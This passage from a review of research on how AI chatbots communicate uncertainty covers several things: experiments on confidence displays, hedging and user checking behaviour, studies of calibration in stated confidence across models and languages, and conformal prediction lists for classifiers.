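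Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared marks at different levels of detail. They gave 192 American graduates eight medical questions modelled on Kim and colleagues', with answers from a newer model, GPT-4o mini, that were again half right and half wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, along with links and a search panel. A control group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other groups saw one of these displays:

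- a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage
- the text with uncertain words shaded in red

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | No clear change | No clear change | 62% |
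| Diagram of arguments | 82% | 52% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | No clear change | No clear change | 65% |

No display improved accuracy. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, although a warning should make them agree less. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. Because the AI was right half the time, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same increase would have raised accuracy by about 5 points, even though people would have been no better at noticing errors.

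The shading may have reassured people because most of the text was pale and so looked safe. But a model's probability for a word is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model might split its probability between "start" and "begin", which mean the same, and assign a high probability to the wrong drug. Bo and colleagues raise the same concern about their own highlighting, which people could understand correctly only if they knew it referred to words rather than meaning.

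### Less checking with more detail

The diagram of arguments did not change agreement but reduced checking. People who saw it were less likely to click links or search the web, and they more often said they had relied on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest the diagram may have helped people judge the answer without consulting other sources.

There is some evidence that the diagram helped people choose which answers to check. Those who saw it searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while the control group's checking did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. The diagram group was also about as accurate as the control group, with less effort.

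However, they accepted wrong answers as often as the control group did. One of them skipped checking "because I found the AI tool to summarize all key information", a reason that concerns the answer's completeness more than its accuracy. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the display design, because each level had its own visual form and the word shading used a different measure of uncertainty from the other two.

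*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment at the University of Copenhagen, found a similar fall in checking. The 208 participants saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims, each with a percentage showing how certain the AI was, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Two documents that the AI had used were one click away on the same page. All three groups got graded answers, since everyone saw the verdict and percentage. One group saw nothing more, one also saw reasons for the verdict, and one also saw what had raised or lowered the AI's certainty.

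| What people saw with the percentage | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Explaining the uncertainty had no detectable effect on how often people used the AI's correct or incorrect verdicts, but it made them much less likely to open all the evidence. The explanations were often hard to follow. One justified a certainty of 31% partly by matching "expended to" in the evidence with "invested in building" in the claim. Some participants found such explanations contradictory, while others used them to decide when to trust the AI less.

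People in all three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. The evidence is a likely explanation, and participants named it as the basis for their decision more often than anything else. The percentages can't explain it, because the experimenters had balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts. About two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the links led to outside websites, people clicked one on only about a third of questions.

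These results suggest that making sources easy to open may matter more than describing the doubt in detail. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, examined hedges and citations together. Six people answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot that cited a source for each answer. They opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. When they opened it, they accepted 58% of answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an irrelevant one. The hedge seems to have prompted people to open the source, and they then seem to have used its relevance to decide whether to accept the answer. With six people this is only suggestive, and a relevant source doesn't guarantee a right answer.

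### Choosing what to check

Users can't check every claim in a long answer, so they have to choose which ones to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 regular chatbot users read biographies and explanations written by a language model. Very specific details often made these users suspicious, although people tend to take a precise figure from a human adviser as a sign of knowledge. Vague passages also raised doubts. The users didn't always know what to make of their reactions, and one wasn't sure whether they felt uncertain about a passage.

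Mei and colleagues then built a tool that groups the doubtful parts of an answer, ranks them by how much attention they deserve, and gives context and suggested actions for each. They compared it with ordinary confidence cues in a test where 18 people had limited resources to check an answer before passing it on. With the tool, people checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding.

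Both versions marked doubt, so the study doesn't show whether either is better than an unmarked answer. Its participants were also there to check the text, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may not plan to check the answer.

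## Whether a chatbot's stated confidence is right, and what users learn about it

Signs of doubt help people choose which answers to check only if they appear mostly on wrong answers and people notice them. The first condition fails when a chatbot is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The second fails when the chatbot has useful information about its own reliability that never reaches the user.

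The experiments below that involved people compare graded answers with unqualified ones, or accurate confidence with inaccurate confidence. None included strictly scoped answers, although two tests of models alone included abstention.

### What models know and what users can tell

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. When it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to its chosen letter can measure its confidence, but users don't normally see this number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information users miss.

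GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For the trivia, the model was then shown its own answer and asked whether it was true or false, and the probability of "true" was used as its confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and its usual explanations. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probabilities.

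Steyvers and colleagues then compared the models' probabilities with people's estimates using two measures. Calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. If people give 90% confidence to each answer in a group and 60% of the answers are right, the error for that group is 0.30. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment.

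| | Model's own probabilities | People, usual explanations | People, wording matched to the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5: discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2: calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM2: discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o: calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o: discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

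With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. People who thought they knew a topic well did no better than the rest. For GPT-4o, people's calibration was almost as good as the model's, meaning they had a reasonable idea of how often it was right, but they were still poor at telling which answers were wrong.

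People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made them unusually hard. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions people saw, but on 85% of the larger sample they came from. Someone who expected its normal accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions.

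### The effects of wording and length

In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's estimates followed the wording closely.

Longer explanations also raised people's estimates, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no real difference. Some explanations were poor guides because the models had been instructed to write them. When told to explain why it was unsure of a correct physics answer, GPT-3.5 suggested that two carts that had stuck together might be moving in different directions.

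The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where they happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match was "not sure" when the model's probability was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Matching narrowed the discrimination gap by about two-thirds for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM2.

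These figures are somewhat too favorable because they use the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs tested, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and calibration error was 0.20, still better than with the usual explanations. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording was consistently informative, and people who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording.

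Matching the wording didn't improve people's own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better wording helped people notice doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to improve on them. People who could look up the answer or ask an expert might have benefited more.

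### How good stated confidence is now

Many chatbots don't reveal their word probabilities, so the simplest way to get a graded answer is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether a model's reports are good estimates of how likely its answers are to be correct.

Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered without reasoning at length first. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B in its thinking mode reasoned at length before answering.

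Across all the tests, stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.77 at separating right answers from wrong ones. It scored an average of 0.16 higher at predicting whether the model would later give the answer or abstain. Word probabilities showed no such difference, and in the models that didn't reason first, they also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

Such a difference could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will predict abstention perfectly, however often the model is wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that word probabilities could explain. In the models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted abstention but predicted correctness no better than chance.

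A stated confidence of 90% from one of these models therefore partly reflects the model's readiness to give the answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right. This is also a problem for scoped answers if the model itself determines when to abstain. All eight models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but by only 3 to 26 percentage points.

Confidence stated as a number can be especially uninformative. On one test, Gemma 4 gave its confidence as 100% on more than 98% of questions, although none of the four models that answered without reasoning got half of the test right. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. They gave it short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and is known not to be in the white one. That leaves open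 whether the pencil is in the blue box, so the model should express doubt.

| How the model could express doubt | Wrongly expressed certainty |
|---|---|
| In words, such as "might" | 14% |
| By saying "I don't know" | 27% |
| With a score from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages numeric scores. Mazzaccara and colleagues asked the model how confident it was about the answer to the question, and counted any score below 5 as doubt. A score of 5 might therefore reflect certainty that the puzzle couldn't be solved, but it wouldn't count as doubt. They also tested only one small model, without letting it reason first, and cite evidence that larger models and reasoning both reduce overconfidence.

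Still, the result complicates the case for giving users confidence as a number. People agree more easily on what "80%" means than on what "likely" means, but this helps little if the model gives "100%" for every question.

### Training models to hedge more faithfully

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tried to improve how models express uncertainty through training. They asked a model the same question ten times and measured how consistent its answers were. If about six in ten answers named the same film director, they added "likely" to that answer, and if nearly all did, they added "certain". They then trained the model on the hedged answers.

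Each model's score measured how closely the confidence in its wording matched the consistency of its answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. Before training, the three models (OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 13B and Tülu 3 8B) scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59, while the better of two training methods raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. That method also lowered OLMo 2 13B's accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

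This training matches a model's wording to how consistently it gives an answer, not to whether the answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is therefore trained to present it as certain. Some of the hedged answers are also odd. In one, the trained model named a film's director but added that it was "unlikely" that this person had directed it, which is of little use to the user. Eikema and colleagues didn't test how users reacted.

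The leading chatbots are newer than any of these models and may be more accurate. Greater accuracy reduces overconfidence even if stated confidence doesn't change, but it doesn't by itself help users tell which answers are wrong.

Second, reasoning may make stated confidence more informative. In four of seven comparisons in Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than word probabilities did. This is partly because a single word's probability captures little of the doubt in a long chain of reasoning. However, in 15 of 16 tests of these models, stated confidence was still a better predictor of whether the model would abstain than of whether its answer was correct.

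### Confident wording in other languages

The evidence so far comes from English, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, with instructions to include a phrase indicating confidence. GPT-4o's phrasing followed each language's habits. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong, such as "I'm certain".

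In a separate experiment, bilingual people saw the openings of answers to hard trivia questions in English and in French, German or Japanese. They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Each language had 45 participants.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
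| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer when the wording is strong | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is the product of the other two. It is only a rough estimate, because people judged trivia answers while the error rates come from exam questions.

Japanese speakers relied more on answers with a phrase expressing confidence, weak or strong, when the answers were in Japanese than when they were in English. The same people answered in both languages, so differences between participants can't explain this. Hedges are common in Japanese, so readers may treat "I think" as politeness rather than a warning.

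Rathi and colleagues conclude that the extra hedges in Japanese don't protect users. Their estimate doesn't fully show this, because it leaves out how often strong wording appears. GPT-4o used it in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and at most 41% of its Japanese ones. Multiplying these shares by the last row of the table suggests that people would rely on strongly worded errors in about 3% of all English answers, 5% of German ones and no more than 5% of Japanese ones. This calculation doesn't count weakly worded errors, some of which Japanese speakers would also rely on.

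The experiment also included plain answers, such as "The answer is…". In English, people tend to rely on these even more than on answers that express strong confidence. Leaving out any mention of confidence therefore doesn't make users more cautious.

### Overall accuracy and confidence in each answer

If a chatbot's confidence is inaccurate, users might still learn from experience how much to trust it. Rechkemmer and Yin studied how people combine confidence with other information about a model in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022). Participants made 40 predictions about whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again, answering before and after they saw the model's prediction and its confidence. At the start, they read how accurate the model had been on earlier cases. After 20 predictions, they could also judge it by its record in the experiment.

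People who saw a more confident model thought its predictions were more likely to be right, but they weren't reliably more willing to follow them and didn't report more trust in the model. The model's stated accuracy and its accuracy in the experiment both affected all three measures. Once people had seen the model's record, its accuracy in the experiment generally had the larger effect, although 20 predictions are a small sample.

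According to the supplement by Rechkemmer and Yin, confidence explained 11% of the variation in people's belief that a prediction was right, but less than 1% of the variation in how often they agreed with the model. Stated accuracy had a statistically significant effect on agreement, but also explained less than 1% of the variation.

The experiment's design probably made confidence look less useful than it can be. Different groups saw models with different levels of confidence, so it mainly tested whether people follow a high-confidence model more than a low-confidence one, not whether they use differences in one model's confidence to decide which predictions to follow. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which people trusted the same model more on its high-confidence predictions.

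*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe both affect their trust in it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes survey results in which trust tended to rise with experience if the system was right at least 70% of the time, and to fall if it was right less often.

### Learning after confident errors

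Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied how people adjust when an AI's stated confidence becomes misleading. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence percentage. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

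In the control group, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so every answer with confidence above 55% was right. By the usual definition, the AI was underconfident on those answers, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it calibrated. Its confidence was excellent at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.96 on the scale Steyvers and colleagues used.

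With the best possible strategy, people would have judged about 91% of answers correctly, and the control group judged 89% correctly. People can therefore learn to use even badly calibrated percentages if the percentages separate right answers from wrong ones and people find out immediately whether each answer was right.

After the tenth question, other groups saw some confident errors, in which the AI was wrong but stated 70% to 100% confidence. The AI then behaved as before. The table shows what happened after different numbers of these errors.

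| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judged correctly, up to question 40 | Judged correctly, after question 40 | Later winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
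| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

After five or more errors, people got better again at using the percentages to make judgements towards the end, but their bets on those judgements hardly recovered. Their caution was reasonable after a run of confident errors, but it cost them money once the AI's confidence was informative again.

The experiment also tested the opposite fault, in which the AI gave five correct answers in a row with only 10–40% confidence. People's bets fell less than after five confident errors, but their later earnings fell almost as much, to 4.2 cents a question, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. This counts against Warren and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots should err towards low confidence.

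### Users' confidence in themselves

People can also decide what to check by how sure they are of their own view, but this safeguard is less independent than it seems because a chatbot's confidence can affect how sure they are. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether other people earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 alongside an AI that showed its confidence, and 40 alone again. Everyone who saw the AI's predictions saw graded answers, so the main comparison was between the three stages.

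The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%. People were right about 64% of the time on their own. While they worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. Some of this shift remained after the AI was gone, although their accuracy hadn't changed. The shift happened even when people only watched the AI make decisions.

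For most participants, this made their self-confidence less accurate. Of the 270, 201 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made them more overconfident. At first, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, but this relationship disappeared once the AI was involved.

Feedback on whether each prediction was right weakened the effect, and the shift in the final stage was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues had no group that did all three stages without an AI, so practice may explain part of the change. Practice can't easily explain all of it, because some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident.

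Overconfident people can also reject good advice. When the AI advised people, those whose self-confidence was less accurate rejected more of its right answers and made worse final decisions, although they also accepted fewer of its wrong answers. A confident chatbot could therefore make some users surer of themselves and lead them to rely on it too little.

### Doubt in real conversations

Outside experiments, uncertain wording in an answer seems to make little difference to whether users question it. Biswas and Lin looked at what preceded users' objections and requests for support in real conversations. If an answer contained uncertain wording, the odds that the user would ask for support instead of carrying on were about 10% higher, and the odds that they would dispute the answer were about 4% higher.

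Uncertain wording was more clearly linked to users' replies in technical help, where it went with more requests for support but fewer objections. Partial refusals were more strongly linked to both kinds of reply, and people seeking information were especially likely to object after a refusal. These comparisons don't show cause and effect, because chatbots may express more doubt or refuse more often on questions that users would have pursued anyway.

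In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were nearly three times as common in technical help as in writing tasks. Technical users may find out sooner when an answer is wrong, for example when a program doesn't run.

Answers also gave users little to check. About 32% used phrases that suggested outside support, such as references to research or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The phrase detector made many mistakes, though not enough to explain the difference, and some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may get only another answer from the same model, which is weak evidence about whether the first was right.

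### Why users can't correct for bad calibration without feedback

Suppose a chatbot says "90%" on every answer but is right only 70% of the time. A user who learned the truth each time would typically see six errors in the first 20 answers. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would make six or more errors in only about one in 90 sets of 20 answers, so the user would have good reason to discount the number. But if the user learned the truth about only one answer in ten, collecting the same amount of evidence would take 200 answers. After the first 50, the user would know the truth about five, and there is a better than even chance that at most one of those would be wrong, which would make few people suspicious.

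Most chatbots are harder to learn about than this, because they use several levels of confidence and may be more reliable on some topics than others. The user would need to know how enough answers at each level turned out.

The outcomes users do learn can also mislead them. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 answers at "95%" and 20 at "60%", and 60 of the first group and 12 of the second are right. A sensible user with little time checks only the 60% answers, finds that exactly 60% are right, and concludes that the chatbot's percentages are accurate. The user never discovers that only 75% of the "95%" answers are right, or that this group contains 20 of the chatbot's 28 errors. Sah and colleagues' participants likewise checked confident advisers less often than unsure ones.

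Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get no feedback on a model's performance judge it partly by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure. This works if they are usually right when they feel sure, but it also leads them to trust a model more when it makes the same mistakes they do. They also learn little this way about the model's accuracy on questions they can't answer themselves, which are often the reason for asking a chatbot.

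A developer can judge a chatbot's confidence better than a user can, because it can test the chatbot on thousands of questions with known answers and check how often the chatbot is right at each level of confidence. The developer can then adjust the percentages before users see them, or use the results to decide which answers a scoped system should withhold. Adjusting the percentages can fix calibration, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same confidence.

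## Lists of possible answers

A developer who has tested a system on questions with known answers can also use the results to decide how many candidate answers it should show. If a photo of a rash could show any of three conditions, the system can name all three instead of guessing. Such a list expresses uncertainty about categories, as a range does about numbers. It is graded because a longer list signals more doubt, and scoped because it rules out the answers it leaves out.

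Most of the evidence on lists of possible answers comes from studies of classifiers, which sort images or text into fixed categories. The chatbot studies look at showing several answers to one question. None of the experiments below compared lists with strictly scoped answers.

### Building a list that is right at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction is a method for building lists that contain the right answer at a rate the designer chooses. A common version has four steps:

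1. Take a trained model that gives every possible answer a score.
2. Run it on new test cases with known answers, and note the score it gives the right answer each time.
3. Rank these scores from highest to lowest and count down to position (number of test cases + 1) × chosen rate, rounded up. The score there is the cut-off.
4. For each new case, list every answer that scores at least the cut-off.

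Suppose a model scores nine photos of rashes, and its scores for the right diagnosis are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. The designer wants lists that include the right diagnosis 80% of the time. The cut-off's position among the nine scores is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 30%. For a rate of 90%, the cut-off is the ninth score, 10%. The table shows the lists for two new photos.

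| | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | List at 80% | List at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photo | 85% | 10% | 5% | Eczema | Eczema, psoriasis |
| Second photo | 40% | 35% | 25% | Eczema, psoriasis | All three |

The method works because the score of a new photo's right diagnosis, when ranked with the scores from the nine test cases, is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking in the top eight, and the list includes the right diagnosis whenever it does. A higher rate such as 95% needs more test cases, at least 19, because with only nine the method has to list every condition.

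The designer sets how often the lists contain the right answer, and the model's scores don't have to be accurate for the lists to meet that rate. If the model often gives the right answer a low score, the cut-off falls and the lists get longer. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) therefore judges these systems by how short their lists are.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average over many cases, not to any one list. If the scores in the table were accurate, the first photo's 80% list would have an 85% chance of being right and the second photo's a 75% chance. The differences can be much larger. If rare conditions made up a tenth of cases, a system with 95% lists could be right for 98% of patients with common conditions and only 68% of those with rare ones.

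Hullman and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee the rate for each individual case without making assumptions about the data. Some methods can guarantee it for groups chosen in advance, but they need more test cases. The guarantee also fails if new cases differ from the test cases, for example if the model was tested on photos from clinics and patients send blurry ones from their phones.

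Descriptions of these lists often obscure this limit. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* says a 95% list containing diseases B and D means the disease is one of the two "with 95% probability". In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) introduced the list to some participants with the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". Most readers would take that to be about the case in front of them.

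### Lists of varying length against lists of three

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether people benefit from a list's length as a sign of how sure the model is. Each of their 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Participants chose from 10 or 20 labels, all visible on the screen, and saw the right answer after each response.

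One group got no help, a second always saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal lists, which averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels depending on the task. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and neither showed scores or which label the model ranked first.

In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal lists than with lists of three. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with lists of three. Conformal lists also improved accuracy over no help in every task, while lists of three did so reliably in only two. There was no consistent effect on speed.

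Conformal lists helped most when they contained a single label. A single-label list is much like a strictly scoped answer, because the system gives one option only when no other reaches the cut-off. A list of three labels looks the same whether the model's confidence is high or low.

A follow-up with 50 more people supports this explanation. On the emotion task, a less refined version of the method produced lists averaging 2.8 labels instead of 2.5, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on lists of any given length, but fewer lists had only one label.

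The model's first choice was more accurate than people using the lists on the emotions and the names, but not on the objects. It was right for 67.2% of the emotions, well above what people achieved with either list. No group saw only the model's first choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a list is better than an unqualified answer.

### Longer lists and unfamiliar images

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) gave 600 participants a much harder task. Each labelled 16 photos, choosing from 1,000 labels with the help of a search tool. Four photos were similar to the model's training data. The experimenters made the other 12 differ from that data by blurring them or adding artificial snow or frost.

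One group got no help. The other groups saw either the model's best guess with its score, its ten best guesses with their scores, or a conformal list, built to include the correct answer 95% of the time. The conformal list was ordered by likelihood but had no scores.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that conformal lists made people less accurate on familiar photos than the fixed displays did. The exception was photos that were hard for the model but still produced fairly short lists. The table shows accuracy on these photos and on the unfamiliar ones.

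| Photos | Average length of conformal list | Best guess | Ten best guesses | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, shorter lists | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Unfamiliar, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, shorter lists | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Unfamiliar, hard, longer lists | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The advantage in the first row is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. On hard familiar photos, the conformal lists were longer, averaging about 50 labels, and accuracy with them fell to 53%.

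On hard, unfamiliar photos, conformal lists did better than both fixed displays. The model's ten best guesses included the right label for only 60% of the photos in the third row and 20% of those in the last, while the conformal lists included it for 90% of both. The conformal lists had to be very long to do this. The guarantee didn't apply to these altered photos, and in other samples the lists included the right label only about 80% of the time.

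The conformal lists helped with the photos in the third row, where people with no help scored 24%. But on the photos in the last row, the lists were better than the misleading ten guesses without being much better than no help. People with no help scored 52% on those photos, about the same as people with conformal lists and far more than people with ten guesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing no predictions might be better in such cases.

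### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments used different comparison lists. Cresswell and colleagues' lists of three did not indicate the model's confidence, so only the conformal lists could show when it was high. Zhang and colleagues' lists of ten included a score for every label, which gave people more information about each option than the conformal lists did. When the scores were reliable, as on easy photos, that information was probably more useful than a guaranteed rate of including the correct label. Neither experiment tested a conformal list with scores.

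List length also differed. Conformal lists for familiar photos averaged about 20 labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, roughly ten times as many as in Cresswell and colleagues'. This was partly because Zhang and colleagues selected photos to balance short and long lists. More than half of the familiar photos they could have used would have produced a list of at most one label, so their lists would have been much shorter in ordinary use.

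How much a list's length matters depends on the user. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right answer on a list and someone who picks from it at random. If a list of three contains the right answer 95% of the time, the expert is right that often and the random picker about 32% of the time. If a list of 50 contains the right answer equally often, the expert is still right 95% of the time, but the random picker only about 2%.

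Zhang and colleagues' participants were in between. When people shown conformal lists got a familiar photo wrong, the right label was on their list about 60% of the time. For people shown ten guesses, it was there 80% of the time.

### What a list leaves the user to decide

People can decide how to act by applying the cost-loss rule to a calibrated probability. For example, a doctor who considers a missed melanoma 100 times as bad as an unneeded test should test whenever the chance of melanoma is above 1%. A list such as "psoriasis or melanoma" doesn't give that chance, which could be 2% or 60%.

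Hullman and colleagues describe several ways a user might fill this gap. Suppose half of all patients have condition A, a third have B and a sixth have C, and one patient's 95% list names only B and C.

- A user who treats the listed conditions as equally likely gives each a 50% chance.
- A user who divides the 95% according to how common the conditions are gives B a 63% chance and C a 32% chance.
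- A user who knows how often B and C turned out to be right when this exact list appeared can work out the actual chances.
- A cautious user looks for the action whose worst result, whichever listed condition is right, is least bad.

The second approach can be wrong because whatever led the model to list B and C for this patient may point to C, even though B is more common. The third approach avoids this mistake, but few users have such records, and with hundreds of labels, most lists rarely appear twice.

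Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and others that the fourth rule is best for someone who wants to limit the worst outcomes and knows only the list and its guarantee. Under this rule, the doctor would test whenever melanoma was on the list, however unlikely it was.

The rule can be dangerous because it ignores anything that isn't on the list. The right diagnosis is missing from 5% of 95% lists on average, so a list without melanoma doesn't show that the chance of melanoma is below 1%. Whoever chooses the rate partly decides how much risk the user takes, as the designer of a scoped system does.

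Lists still have practical advantages. Calibrating probabilities across many categories takes a lot of data, while conformal prediction can use whatever scores a model produces. A short list can also help a busy doctor decide what to look into. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians said they would use lists to rule out conditions that make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

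Even a calibrated probability can lead to a worse decision if a doctor follows it and ignores something the model doesn't know, such as that a mole has recently changed.

### Several answers from one chatbot

All of these findings about conformal lists come from classifiers. Conformal prediction can also work with a language model on multiple-choice questions, but an open question has no fixed set of answers. A chatbot can instead answer it several times and show all the results. This shows users roughly how consistent its answers are, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is right.

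*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 people and a single question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants read one, two or three passages that the experimenters had edited from GPT-3.5's answers. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. Participants couldn't look anything up or reply to the chatbot. Those who read one passage effectively saw an unqualified answer.

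When passages disagreed, people rated the AI's ability about 0.16 standard deviations lower. Their comprehension scores were about 0.13 standard deviations higher after Lee and colleagues controlled for how many passages were right and which came first. Without those controls, the scores were about the same whether or not the passages agreed. One of the three comprehension questions asked for the main answer, so the scores partly measured whether people chose the right country.

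Comprehension improved with two passages but not with three. Lee and colleagues also used their data to estimate the effect for models with accuracies from 50% to 98%. At every level, two passages would lead to better comprehension than one, while three would generally lead to worse. Some participants said the contradictions had made them stop and think, but with three passages some simply went with the majority.

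Lee and colleagues also asked people for their answers before they read anything. The table shows how many of those who disagreed with the AI's majority answer switched to it.

| Person's first answer | Passages | Switched to the AI's majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All right | 36 of 38 (95%) |
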